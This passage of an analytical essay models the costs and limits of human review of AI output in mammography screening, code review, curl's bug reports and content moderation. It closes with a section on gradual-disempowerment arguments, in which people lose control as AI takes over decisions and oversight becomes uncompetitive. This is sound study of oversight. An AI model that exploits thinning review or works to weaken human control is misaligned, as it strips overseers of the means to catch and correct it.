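*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) appears to find the opposite. It compared each reader's decisions early and late in a session, for 360 readers in the English programme and mammograms from 1,069,566 women. A session ended when a reader entered no decision for 20 minutes.

| Position in session | Mean reading time | Women the reader wanted to recall |
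|---|---|---|
| Start | 73.7 seconds | 4.66% |
| 100th woman | 60.6 seconds | 3.69% |
| 200th woman | 55.1 seconds | 3.24% |

Readers got a quarter faster and raised fewer false alarms, with no measured loss of sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught). At the Swedish rate, the faster pace saves about 40 cents a reading.

The result on missed cancers is less certain than the one on recalls. For every five more women in a session, the odds of finding a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 more women, that compounds to a fall in the odds of about 8%, with a range from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. The study therefore rules out a collapse in attention, but not a modest loss.

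Taylor-Phillips and colleagues estimate that the difference in recall rates would amount to 28,400 unnecessary recalls in a programme of 2 million women a year. That figure applies the difference between the start of a session and the 200th woman to everyone, though most women would not be 200th. It also counts one reader's recommendations, before the second reader and arbitration. Longer sessions would therefore prevent far fewer unnecessary recalls than the estimate suggests.

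In half of the original trial, the two readers went through the same batch in opposite orders, so the women one reader saw last were the ones the other saw first. Both readers sped up and recalled fewer women as they went on, so harder cases at the start of the batch can't explain the change.

Radiologists probably become more reluctant to recall women as a session goes on. In Norway, they seem to have found slightly fewer cancers as a result. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe an earlier study there of 148 radiologists and 610,104 women. Over the first 100 readings, false alarms fell by 10 per 1,000 women and cancers found fell by 0.2 per 1,000, or about 50 fewer false alarms for each cancer not found. The Norwegian researchers had no data on missed cancers and could not rule out that radiologists had moved difficult cases around.

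### Why the two results differ

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues compared cases within a session, while Ivanovic and colleagues compared whole shifts. If a long worklist makes a radiologist hurry from the first scan, they read every scan that day less accurately, and only a comparison between shifts would show the effect.

The English readers also set their own pace and took breaks when they liked. Someone who felt tired after reading 80 women's mammograms could stop, so the readings at position 150 come from people who felt able to go on. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at sessions above a given length. That check accounts for differences between fast and slow readers, but not for readers choosing when to stop. Neuroradiologists with patients waiting have less freedom to stop.

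A brain or spine scan also has far more images and possible findings to consider than a mammogram. Reading 200 mammograms takes a bit over three hours at these speeds, so we can't infer much from the English results about the tenth hour of a shift.

Records from a teleradiology practice, whose radiologists read scans remotely, cover 2.9 million examinations from 2015, with 4,294 known major errors. Shifts with a major error averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts. A busy shift has more chances for an error even if the risk per examination never changes, so this difference is not strong evidence against heavy loads. Shift sizes had a standard deviation of 60. At a constant risk per examination, shifts with an error would therefore average about 68 + 60²/68, or 121 examinations, very close to the recorded 119.

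The errors came a median of 10 hours into the shift and peaked between the 10th and 12th hours. If radiologists read scans at an even pace over a 12-hour shift and made errors at a constant rate, the median would be about 6 hours. Unless they read far more scans towards the end of the shift, long hours seem to matter more than the number of scans in this practice.

Annual volume has a different effect, because it mostly reflects how much practice a radiologist gets. AuntMinnieEurope reports on a Norwegian study led by Solveig Roth Hoff that covered 2.3 million screening examinations and 121 radiologists. Sensitivity was 87% for radiologists who read 100 examinations a year, 89% at 4,000 and 90% at 10,000. At the same volumes, false alarms before the consensus meeting fell from 5.3% to 4.0% and then 3.6%. The cancer detection rate was 4.7 per 1,000 examinations at 10,000 a year, but only 3.9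 at 18,000.

Hoff's team recommends 4,000 to 10,000 readings a year per reader. At the Norwegian mean of 41 seconds each, 10,000 readings take only 114 hours, so screening alone wouldn't overwork anyone in that range. Giving the same readings to fewer people could save money and reduce false alarms, as long as each person reads them in sessions of reasonable length. However, the best readers may have chosen to read more, in which case the gain from moving readings to them would have little to do with practice.

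### AI-written code and the depth of review

In code review, AI has increased volume much faster than companies have added reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

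By the end, the company was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, with 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% of changes to 84%.

These percentages don't show how the extra work was divided, so the table converts them into numbers of changes, assuming that the higher shares still held in early 2025.

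| For every 100 changes in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Only 26 of the 210 additional changes got a review with comments. Another 96 were approved without comment, and 88 got no human review. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month, as before, but approved about twice as many without comment.

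He et al. estimate that the load per reviewer about doubled, based on dividing all changes by the number of reviewers. The load grew by a factor of about 1.6 when counting only changes that a person reviewed. The median size of a change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

Suppose a review with comments costs $85 and a silent approval $9, the mean and median costs from Google's data. Human review then costs about $3,800 for the original 100 changes and $6,800 for the later 310. Volume triples but the cost rises only 1.8 times, because most of the added changes get a cheap approval or no human review. If each automated review costs $20, the middle of Anthropic's typical price range, the total including human review rises from about $4,100 to $12,100, or 2.9 times, nearly as fast as volume. The company may well pay less for its automated reviews.

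Quality did not obviously fall. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one went down slightly, and authors weren't noticeably more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But many bugs take longer to surface, and counting reversals misses code that works but is hard to maintain. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

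In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% of developers said keeping up with review had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22% said it had become easier. Similarly, 47% said they more often fell short of the thoroughness they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often, and 42% felt more pressure to review quickly, while 13% felt less.

AI review tools did not clearly relieve that pressure. Most respondents thought AI had made their reviewing faster and better, but those who used it for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. The most likely explanation is that people with too much to review are the ones who turn to AI. Even so, if the tools had solved the problem, their users should have had less difficulty keeping up than they reported.

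### Waiting times and rising approval rates

Evidence on waiting is mixed. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures on more than 10,000 developers, compiled by Faros AI, a company that sells engineering analytics. Teams with heavy AI use merged 98% more changes, but review time was 91% longer and the average change was 154% larger. Review time probably includes waiting, so reviewers may not have spent nearly twice as long on each change.

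However, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) reports that accepted changes by OpenAI's Codex agent closed in a median of 18 minutes, compared with 3.9 hours for human-written ones. Both findings can be right, because a developer who asks an agent for a small fix and merges it personally doesn't have to wait for a busy colleague to review it.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written changes in open-source projects during 2025. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Comments per review fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews.

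Yu and colleagues think the reviewers had got used to approving AI code and were inspecting it less. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects didn't rise, so people weren't becoming more lenient about everything. But the agents also improved during 2025, and better code would produce more approvals and fewer comments even if reviewers read every line. They see the link between rising approvals and falling comments as a sign of declining effort, but a reviewer who approves a change has less to write about. The study didn't include a test with planted faults, which would separate these explanations.

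### Bug reports at curl

Open-source projects have little control over how many bug reports they receive, whereas companies can decide how much AI-written code to produce. curl, a free program for transferring data, has billions of installations, and a small group of maintainers checks every report of a security flaw. curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, has described the workload in a series of posts.

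At first the problem was false alarms. More than 15% of reports to the curl project used to describe a real vulnerability, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). Many of the invalid reports were AI-generated nonsense that took a long time to disprove. Stenberg (2025) counted 12 submissions through the main reporting site in one December week, with no confirmed vulnerabilities. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

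The workload then grew even though the reports improved. By April 2026, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). In the time it took to receive 100 reports in 2025, with fewer than 5 real vulnerabilities, about 200 now arrived, with around 31, so there were at least six times as many vulnerabilities to fix.

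A false report can be closed once someone disproves it, but a real one needs a patch, a search for when the flaw first appeared, a public advisory and a lot of correspondence. The average report therefore probably takes more work to handle than before, even though reviewers go through fewer reports to find each real flaw. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg describes spending almost every working day on reports, which pushed aside everything else in the project.

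The reports also come in bursts. In May, when the average was a little over one a day, Stenberg (2026) received 18 within 24 hours, as many as in two months two years earlier. If reports arrived independently at that May average, 18 in a day would practically never happen, so the simple queueing formula, which assumes independent arrivals, would badly underestimate the delays. Letting this queue grow is also risky because any report in it could describe a flaw that attackers can use.

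In July 2026 the curl project stopped accepting security reports for a month, which few companies could do. *curl summer of bliss* (2026) had announced the pause two weeks ahead. Stenberg writes in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that the maintainers rested and got back to reviewing proposed features. Ordinary bug reports and code changes piled up a little while people were away, and the team later cleared them. Security reports did not surge as soon as the pause ended, and in mid-August Stenberg still described their frequency as rather low.

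By late October the maintainers were overloaded again, and the project began handling less serious vulnerabilities in public so that outsiders could share the work. It also set a stricter threshold for calling something a vulnerability, which reduces the number of advisories to write without anyone having to review faster.

One batch in November shows how much that bar matters. *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities, of which the maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs and one was completely wrong. The false-alarm rate was 89% if only vulnerabilities count as correct, and 9% if any real bug does. Either way, people had to read all 45, and eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote the post.

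Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. The poll was informal, so it can't show how common the problem is. Curl was also not typical in 2025, because the number of reports it received rose sharply while the number sent to comparable projects that paid for reports stayed flat or fell slightly.

### Moderators and volume

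With a fixed quota, moderation costs rise roughly in proportion to volume. If each moderator handles 900 videos a day, an extra 90,000 videos a day requires 100 more moderators, whose total pay would be about $1,000 a day at the Colombian rate. Contractors can avoid hiring by raising the quota. The rise in the Moroccan quota, for example, would let the same staff handle 80% more videos, though perhaps with more mistakes.

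Platforms can also move the work to another country. TBIJ reports that Meta moved its African moderation from Kenya to Ghana after moderators in Kenya sued, and that conditions in Ghana were even worse. Moving the work changes the hourly cost of review, but the hours needed still grow with the number of posts.

Automation can let a platform moderate more posts without a proportional increase in staff. An expert told TBIJ in 2022 that the computing needed to moderate video with AI was prohibitively expensive. Two years later, TikTok gave the 80% figure for automated removals mentioned earlier. In November 2024, TBIJ reported that more than 100 of TikTok's UK safety jobs were at risk, and in February 2025 the company made redundancies in its safety teams worldwide. The timing is consistent with AI replacing these workers, though TikTok may also have cut jobs in some countries to move them to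 others.

The number of moderators a platform needs depends on how many posts still reach people and how long those posts take to review. We can't work out TikTok's number from the 80%, because that figure leaves out every post that a person checked and left up. Suppose software settles 60% of 10 million flagged posts a day. The other 4 million need about 4,400 moderators, each reviewing 900 posts a day. If the number of flagged posts doubles and software settles 80% of them, 4 million still reach people, and the platform needs no more staff.

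That holds only if the remaining posts are no harder than before. If they take 50% longer to review because software handles the easy ones, the platform needs about 6,700 moderators or must accept more rushed decisions.

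## Putting measured review costs into models of delegation

Whether a person should check an item depends on what the check costs and what losses it prevents. The basic rule is to check when:

**p × q × L > c + f × F**

Here p is the chance that the item is faulty, q the chance that the check catches the fault, and L the loss if nobody catches it. The staff cost of the check is c, the chance of a false alarm is f, and the cost of following one up is F. If 5% of items are faulty, reviewers catch 80% of the faults and each missed fault costs $100, a check prevents an average loss of $4, so it is worth making if it costs less than that.

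The simplest version of this rule, which *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes as the standard cost-loss model, assumes that checks catch every fault. A $3 check that could prevent a $100 loss is then worth its cost when the chance of a fault exceeds 3%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for errors that remain after review. If 2% of reviewed items are still wrong, the same check is worth its cost only when the chance of a fault exceeds 5%. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) also counts the reviewer's false alarms. Misses and false alarms have different costs, so the threshold for checking an item depends on whether the AI flagged it or passed it.

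### The smallest loss that justifies a check

A check is justified if the loss it would prevent by finding a fault is at least the cost of the check, including false alarms, divided by the chance that it finds one. This threshold equals the cost per fault found, so the figures from the three fields can be used in the rule directly.

| Check | Cost per item | Items per fault found | Smallest loss |
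|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation in Nairobi, half of posts harmful | 8.6 cents | 2 | 18 cents |
| Moderation in Nairobi, 1 post in 100 harmful | 8.8 cents | 103 | $9 |
| Moderation in the US, half of posts harmful | 78 cents | 2 | $1.60 |
| Moderation in the US, 1 post in 100 harmful | 80 cents | 103 | $83 |
| First mammogram reading, Netherlands, at €2.7 | €13.70 | 161 | €2,200 |
| Second reading, England, at €2.7 | €0.39 | 1,280 | €500 |
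| Second reading, Netherlands, at €2.7 | €5.00 | 1,210 | €6,000 |
| Second reading, Barcelona's own costs | €6.40 | 2,600 | €16,700 |
| Second reading, England, at £25.11 | £23 | 1,280 | £29,000 |
| Average code review at Google | $62–$109 | 22 | $1,400–$2,400 |

The moderation rows use the accuracy of Zefr's reviewers, who found 97% of risky videos and wrongly flagged about 2.4% of safe ones. The rows also assume that every wrongly removed post is appealed, and that the appeal takes twice as long as the original decision. Moderators on a 50-second limit may catch fewer harmful posts, and catching half as many would double the loss threshold. The shares of harmful posts are also assumptions, and they affect the threshold more than wages do. Lowering the share from half to 1 in 100 multiplies the threshold by about 50, while moving from Nairobi wages to US wages multiplies it by nine.

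The mammography rows include the cost of assessing every recalled woman, whether or not she had cancer. England's second readings cost so little because arbitration prevented enough recalls for the savings to offset most of the cost of reading.

In the data behind the code review figure, reviewers had found a bug for only two of 44 engineers. Across the full range of plausible yields, the smallest loss that would justify a review could be anywhere from about $400 to $18,000. A bug that takes ten hours of engineers' time to repair costs $1,300, slightly less than the average review, while one that takes a service offline could cost more than many reviews.

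### What a missed cancer costs

The loss side of the rule is at least as uncertain as the cost side. In the Swedish model by Lyth and colleagues, AI-assisted screening raised the detection rate from 0.51% to 0.61%, or 17 more cancers found at screening over about 17,000 mammograms. It also reduced treatment spending by €59,872 and added 10.8 QALYs. Each earlier diagnosis therefore saved about €3,500 in treatment and added 0.64 QALYs, for a total value of roughly €35,000 if a QALY is worth €50,000.

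The British model by Hill and Roadevin implies a much smaller benefit. In the model, adding AI to two human readers finds 239 more cancers at screening per 100,000 women invited and gains 23 QALYs. That is about 0.1 QALYs per cancer, worth about £1,900 at £20,000 per QALY, before any saving on treatment. The estimate looks low, because the model also predicts 54 fewer deaths from breast cancer among those women. Distress from false alarms, and women living longer with a diagnosis, may have offset some of the gain.

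At Swedish reading prices, a second reading in England is worth its cost on either the Swedish or the British estimate of the value of an earlier diagnosis, while one in the Netherlands is worth its cost only on the Swedish estimate. At £25.11 a reading, the English second reading breaks even if an earlier diagnosis is worth £29,000 (about €34,000), which is just below the Swedish estimate and far above the British one. These comparisons may overstate the benefit of a second reading, because the extra cancers found by second readers in the Netherlands tended to be less aggressive.

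### Why people switch abruptly to unchecked delegation

The rule so far assumes that whoever decides on the check also bears the loss. In the model by Huang and colleagues, a worker chooses how much of a task to hand to AI and how much effort to put into verifying the result, and the employer lives with the outcome. If the worker delegates, the chance of a correct result is:

**a + (1 − a) × φ × w**

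Here a is the chance that the AI is right, w is the chance that the worker is right when working alone, and φ is the chance that the worker notices an AI error. A worker who notices an error redoes the task by hand. More effort raises φ, but each extra minute adds less than the one before.

In the paper's illustrative example, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 units more to the worker than failure, so delegating without checking, which lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, reduces the worker's expected benefit by 1.4 units. Delegating is therefore worthwhile for a worker who would need 1.5 units of effort to do the task by hand, but not for one who would need 1.3. The calculation is the same for every task of that kind, so each worker delegates all of them or none. A slight change in ability can therefore move someone from doing all these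 tasks by hand to delegating them all without checking.

The employer has more at stake than the worker. Success is worth 26 units to the employer, who counts only 30% of the worker's effort as a loss. At the point where the worker is indifferent, the employer loses 2.6 units from unchecked delegation and saves about 0.4. This can happen even if nobody is lazy or misjudges the AI.

Checking is worthwhile for the worker only if they are skilled enough at spotting errors. The model therefore has a third outcome, in which the worker delegates everything and verifies it. Better AI can leave the employer worse off if it leads workers who are bad at checking to stop doing the work by hand.

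The switch is abrupt partly because of the assumption that delegating the hundredth task costs the same as delegating the first. When Huang and colleagues added a cost that rises with the share of tasks delegated, partial delegation appeared and the switch became smoother.

Some experimental evidence shows similar switching, though among AI reviewers. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes Claude models checking AI-written summaries of company accounts. The models were told to count a full check as 27 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours, so checking was worthwhile when the chance of an error exceeded 4.5%. Almost every reviewer checked either everything or nothing, switching near that threshold. At a stated error rate of 5%, 54% checked every line. All-or-nothing checking wasn't fully rational, because partial checks would also have had some value.

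### What the chest X-ray data can fill in

Huang and colleagues show how to calibrate their model with Collab-CXR, a dataset in which 33 clinicians read chest X-rays with and without AI. They work through the figures for one clinician and 38 cases. A reading counts as correct only if it matches the experts on all 14 conditions.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician correct alone | 17 of 38 | Measured |
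| AI correct alone | 14 of 38 | Measured |
| Clinician correct with AI | 15 of 38 | Measured |
| Average time alone | 172.5 (presumably seconds) | Measured |
| Average time with AI | 116.8 | Measured |
| Chance of catching an AI error | 9.3% | Calculated from the rows above |
| What a correct result is worth to the clinician | 4,646 | Inferred by assuming the clinician checked the ideal amount |
| Employer's benefit from success and loss from failure | 2,787.6 and 1,858.4 | Chosen by the authors |
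| Employer's weight on the clinician's effort | 0.5 | Chosen by the authors |

Time and error data can fill the first five rows, which in turn determine the sixth, but they don't measure how much anyone cares about a correct diagnosis. The example's two values for the employer add up to the clinician's 4,646, so it effectively assumes that the employer and the clinician have the same amount at stake.

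With these values, the model predicts that the clinician would prefer to work without AI by a margin of 189 units. But the 9.3% depends on a difference of one X-ray, 14 correct versus 15. If the clinician had got one more right with AI and the other inputs had stayed the same, the inferred stakes would fall to about 2,400 and the margin to about 8, almost the point at which the clinician would switch. The result is best read as an illustration of the method, which is how Huang and colleagues present it.

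Moderation and code review data would leave bigger gaps. Published quotas give the time per post, and Google's logs give the time per change, but neither includes the same reviewer's catch rate at different levels of effort. The inspection studies that link speed to faults compare different teams or different code.

### Sharing mammograms between AI and a radiologist

In *Economics of AI and human task sharing for decision-making in screening mammography* (2025), Ahsen, Ayvaci and colleagues compare three ways of reading mammograms in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each woman's images. A radiologist can read everything, AI can decide everything, or AI can clear the low-risk mammograms and pass the rest to a radiologist. The last option is what they call delegation. For a radiologist working alone, the expected cost per mammogram is:

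**cost of reading + chance of recall × cost of follow-up + chance of a missed cancer × cost of litigation**

Reading costs $167.04 per woman screened, follow-up costs $1,224 to $2,612 per woman recalled, and litigation costs $756,156 to $1,157,866 per missed cancer. The radiologists found 85.6% of cancers and recalled 9.5% of healthy women, and about 1.3 women in 1,000 had cancer. With follow-up in the middle of its range and litigation at the bottom, the average cost per woman screened is about $167 for reading, $184 for follow-up and $138 for litigation. The total of $489 is close to the reported $498.

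They tested the strategies on 25,657 mammograms from a competition with 18 AI systems. With cheap AI and low litigation costs, delegating with the best system cost $343.69 per mammogram, against $497.92 for a radiologist alone. The abstract reports a saving of 30.1%, but these figures give 31.0%. With expensive AI and high litigation costs, the saving was 17.5%, and delegation was the best strategy for only four of the 18 systems.

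A radiologist should read a mammogram if the reading is expected to save more in litigation costs than the reading and its false alarms cost. At the prices above, the break-even point is a cancer risk of about 1 in 1,850. The average woman's risk is 1 in 790, so AI should clear only women whose risk is less than half the average.

Two of these prices look too high. The $167.04 comes from Medicare payments for a mammogram and its reading, and probably includes taking the images, which the hospital has to do even if AI reads them. If a reading cost $10, the threshold would fall to about 1 in 3,400, so radiologists would read more mammograms. If AI had cleared half of the mammograms in the test, this lower price would reduce the saving from delegation from $154 to about $76. That would still be 22% of the lower total, because AI would avoid many of the radiologists' false alarms. The saving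 would be smaller in Europe, where programmes recall far fewer healthy women.

The litigation figure matters even more. Ahsen and colleagues define it as an expected cost, allowing for the chance that nobody sues, but they use an average settlement. If only one missed cancer in ten led to a payment, a reading would save more than it cost only when the chance of cancer exceeded about 1 in 180. An organisation that considered only its own costs would then have no reason to read the average mammogram. The model leaves out the harm a missed cancer does to the woman, and adding even a modest value for it would make reading worthwhile again.

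### When the price of a reading reverses the result

European programmes already pay for two readings of each mammogram, so AI can replace one or both. In Hill and Roadevin's model, AI costs £5.91 per mammogram, made up of a £2.02 licence and £3.89 for computing, governance and staff. Replacing one reader saves money on reading only if a human reading costs more than £5.91, while replacing both does so if a human reading costs more than £2.96.

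| Price of one human reading | Saving if AI replaces one reader | Saving if AI replaces both |
|---|---|---|
| £2.35 (Swedish staff cost) | −£3.56 | −£1.21 |
| £4.83 (Wild and colleagues) | −£1.08 | £3.75 |
| £5.90 (Vargas-Palacios and colleagues) | −£0.01 | £5.89 |
| £25.11 (Hill and Roadevin) | £19.20 | £44.31 |

Replacing one reader saves nothing on reading at the three lower prices, but saves £19.20 a mammogram at £25.11. This table leaves out the cost of having a second person read the images when the AI and the remaining reader disagree, which would reduce the savings.

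In the same model, replacing one reader gained 0.00019 QALYs per woman invited, worth £3.80 over her lifetime at £20,000 per QALY. At the Swedish staff cost, reading a single mammogram would lose nearly that much. Replacing both readers gained 0.00009 QALYs, but the uncertainty range ran from a loss of 0.00077 to a gain of 0.00094. A hospital could therefore save money by removing both readers without knowing whether women would be better or worse off.

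In the Swedish model, the savings on reading almost equal the cost of the AI licence. AI saved 0.7 human readings per mammogram, worth €1.89 at €2.7 each, and the licence cost €1.90 per mammogram. The totals were €20,703 saved on reading and €20,840 for the licence. With a slightly slower radiologist or a small discount on the software, the savings would exceed the licence cost.

Lyth and colleagues also tried a price of €4.8, the fee for outsourced readings, and found that AI raised screening costs by €31,752. This seems odd, since AI should save more when the readings it replaces cost more. The increase would make sense if they compared outsourced readings with AI against in-house readings without it. If the hospital outsourced the readings in both cases, AI would save about €16,000.

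### When errors spread

The models so far treat each item separately. An AI agent that misreads one web page may repeat the mistake in every order it places until somebody notices. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, include this in a formula for the cost per action when the agent takes a share a of its actions without review:

**T = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)**

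Here c is the cost of reviewing one action, h the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and β how much errors spread when more actions go unreviewed. If errors don't spread, β is zero and the best choice is again all or nothing. Otherwise the cost is lowest at:

**a = (c − h)/(2βh)**

This holds when h is less than c and the answer is at most 1. If h is greater than c, people should review everything.

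With β at 1.5 and harm at 80% of the review cost, the agent should take only 8% of actions without review. For a lower-stakes agent, the book gives a figure of 78% and describes the harm as a third of the review cost. But a ratio of one third would give 67%, and 78% corresponds to a ratio of 0.3.

The authors point out that nobody has estimated these parameters, but the measured costs of code review can stand in for c. If review would find a bug in 1 change in 22 and the average bug costs $1,000, h is about $45. With β at 1.5, a review cost of $57 leaves 8% of changes unreviewed, and a cost of $104 leaves 43%. With β at 0.5, the unreviewed share ranges from 25% to 100% over the same range of costs. A company can't yet use the formula to decide how many changes to review, but the formula does explain why some review can be worthwhile even when checking a single change costs more than the harm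 it prevents.

*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) simulates delegation over time, where incidents tend to set off further incidents and supervision reduces later risk as well as immediate risk. People working alone gave the best final quality at the highest operating cost, while AI alone gave the worst quality at the lowest cost. The best policy switched between people and AI depending on recent incidents, the cost of human work and a fee for each handover.

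### How hindsight understates the amount of review

All these rules need an estimate of which items are likely to be wrong. An organisation has to choose its cut-off for review in advance, while a researcher who already knows the answers can choose one that sends few good items to review. Ahsen and colleagues apparently picked the best cut-off for each AI system on the same mammograms they used to calculate the savings. Their samples contained only about 32 cancers each, so a cut-off could, by chance, perform much better on them than on new patients.

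Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured how much hindsight changes the estimate of how much review is needed. Four AI models did six kinds of document work from financial services, such as extracting fees from a fund's terms. The reviewer starts with the outputs the AI is least confident about and stops when no more than 1% of the final results are expected to be wrong. Ahuja calculated the amount of review needed with hindsight, and again with a confidence cut-off set on half of the cases and applied to the other half.

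| AI set-up | Share to review with hindsight | Share to review with a cut-off set in advance | Runs within the error limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task | 37.5% | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| Also cites sources and states its confidence | 40.0% | 48.8% | 17 of 20 |
| Also rechecks its own work | 47.0% | 43.5% | 16 of 20 |

The main finding, that choosing the cut-off in hindsight understates the amount of review by about 2.7 times, comes from the first row. There the AI states no confidence, so reviewers can't tell what to skip and have to read everything. When the AI states its confidence, the understatement is only about 1.2 times. In the last row, the cut-off chosen in advance leads to less review than the one chosen in hindsight, because it let too many errors through in four of the 20 runs.

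Ahuja describes self-checking as the only set-up that exceeded the limit, but it did so in four runs and the set-up without it did so in three. More usefully, asking for sources and confidence roughly halves the number of outputs that people must check. At $3 a check, reviewing 1,000 outputs would cost $1,464 instead of $3,000, though in some runs more than 1% of the outputs would still be wrong.

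### Is the cost of a check constant?

Most of these models assign every check the same cost, which does little harm for mammograms. In the German study, the cases that AI tagged as normal took 39 seconds and the others took 67, so using the average of 51 seconds for both is wrong by about a third at most. However, the chance of finding a cancer differed by a factor of about 120 between the two groups, so using one error rate for all mammograms will make a model much less accurate than using one cost.

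Assuming a constant price per reading can still change the result when costs and savings are close. In the Swedish model, if the readings saved were worth only €15,800 because AI removes the quicker ones, the licence would cost €5,000 more than it saved.

Assuming a constant cost per code review is a serious mistake. If software handles the quickest half of reviews, the average cost of a human review roughly doubles, from $57 to $110. The smallest loss that justifies a review would also double if people found bugs in the same share of reviews as before. It might fall if the slow reviews contain most of the bugs, but none of the studies measured how the number of bugs found varies with the length of the review.

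Some models let the cost of review rise. In *NOVA* (2026), a paper on AI-driven discovery, the cost of verification grows with the length of the output, and may grow faster than the length does. That is reasonable for reading a proof, but the number of lines is a poor predictor of how long code review takes. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) assumes that doubling the review effort on one kind of task quadruples the cost of that effort. The measured figures don't support this as a general rule. Russell's code inspectors found about six errors an hour whether they read fast or slowly, and a screening programme that doubles its readings pays about twice as much, provided it can hire the readers it needs.

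Azevedo also calculates how much of an AI's output people must review to reach a target. If the AI is right 55% of the time, the target is 80% and reviewers catch 65% of errors, they must review at least 85% of the output. In the experiment with planted vulnerabilities, developers who were told to focus on security found the easier flaw 62% of the time. At that rate, they would have to review about 90% of the output. Developers with no instructions found it 21% of the time, and at that rate even reviewing everything would not reach the target.

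In Bartolucci and Vivo's queueing model, review also costs more when reviewers are busy, because each check delays the items behind it. A fixed wage per minute fits a radiologist with free time but badly underestimates the cost of holding up a long queue. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* has a related result for a team that can review only a fixed number of cases. The team should start with the cases where review saves the most, so each addition to its capacity is worth less than the last.

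### Cheap checks and scarce reviewers

One reasonable reading of the measured costs is that review is cheap compared with the losses it prevents. An English second reading with arbitration costs about €500 per extra cancer detected, at Swedish prices. Reviewing enough tweets to cut exposure to English hate speech by 80% would cost between 1% and 3% of Twitter's revenue. A typical code review costs $9, and the average cost is still less than that of an hour of an engineer's time. If organisations skip checks like these, the price of each check is unlikely to be the reason.

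On the other reading, reviewers become the bottleneck as AI produces more work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that AI spread first to chat, images and short pieces of code because people can verify these in seconds. It expects a growing range of work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives a simple formula for the share of output that gets checked:

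**m + (1 − m) × V/(κG)**

AI and people together produce G items. Software checks a share m of them, and people have V hours to check the rest, at κ hours per item. If software checks 20% of the items and people have time for half of what remains, 60% get checked.

The software company that He and colleagues studied offers a rough test of whether each reviewer's capacity is fixed. Its output grew by a factor of 3.1 and its number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5. With fixed capacity, the share of changes reviewed by a human should have fallen from 89% to 43%, but it fell only to 68%. The share with a written comment should have fallen from 39% to 19%, and it fell to 21%. Fixed capacity therefore predicts the number of commented reviews very well but underestimates the total. Reviewers approved more changes without comment, so a count of reviewed changes would have hidden most of the shortage.

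Faster work can also lengthen the queue if mistakes come back for repair. Suppose a task takes 30 minutes by hand, with a standard deviation of 15. With AI it takes 5 minutes to check, but one result in ten comes back for 3 hours of repair, so the average is 23 minutes. If one task arrives each hour, Bartolucci and Vivo's formula gives an average wait of 19 minutes by hand and 47 with AI, because the occasional repair delays every task behind it. If a task arrives every 32 minutes, the team is close to overload when working by hand, and AI shortens the average wait from 4.7 hours to 3.2.

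The bottleneck is central to some arguments about gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose control over society step by step as AI takes over their work and decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that companies with strict human oversight would be at a disadvantage and might become uncompetitive. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a process in which human deliberation starts to look inefficient because algorithms are faster, and institutions delegate more. In this account, people then lose the skills to challenge the results, and their formal authority stops mattering.

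The measured costs make the first step of this argument plausible. At Google in 2016, an engineer cost $5,200 a week and produced about four changes, so each change cost about $1,300. Review was about 8% of that, so skipping it would have saved very little. If AI could write the same change for $20, an $85 review would be 81% of the cost, and a competitor that skipped it would pay about a fifth as much per change.

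Whether the competitor gains depends on who pays for the bugs. If review finds a bug in 1 change in 22, a company that skips it loses money when each bug costs the company more than about $1,900, but profits when customers or strangers bear most of that loss. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* makes this point about unverified AI in general, and proposes liability rules that would make companies pay for the damage. The competitive argument is therefore strongest where harm is hard to trace, and much weaker where the organisation that saves on checking also pays for the mistakes.

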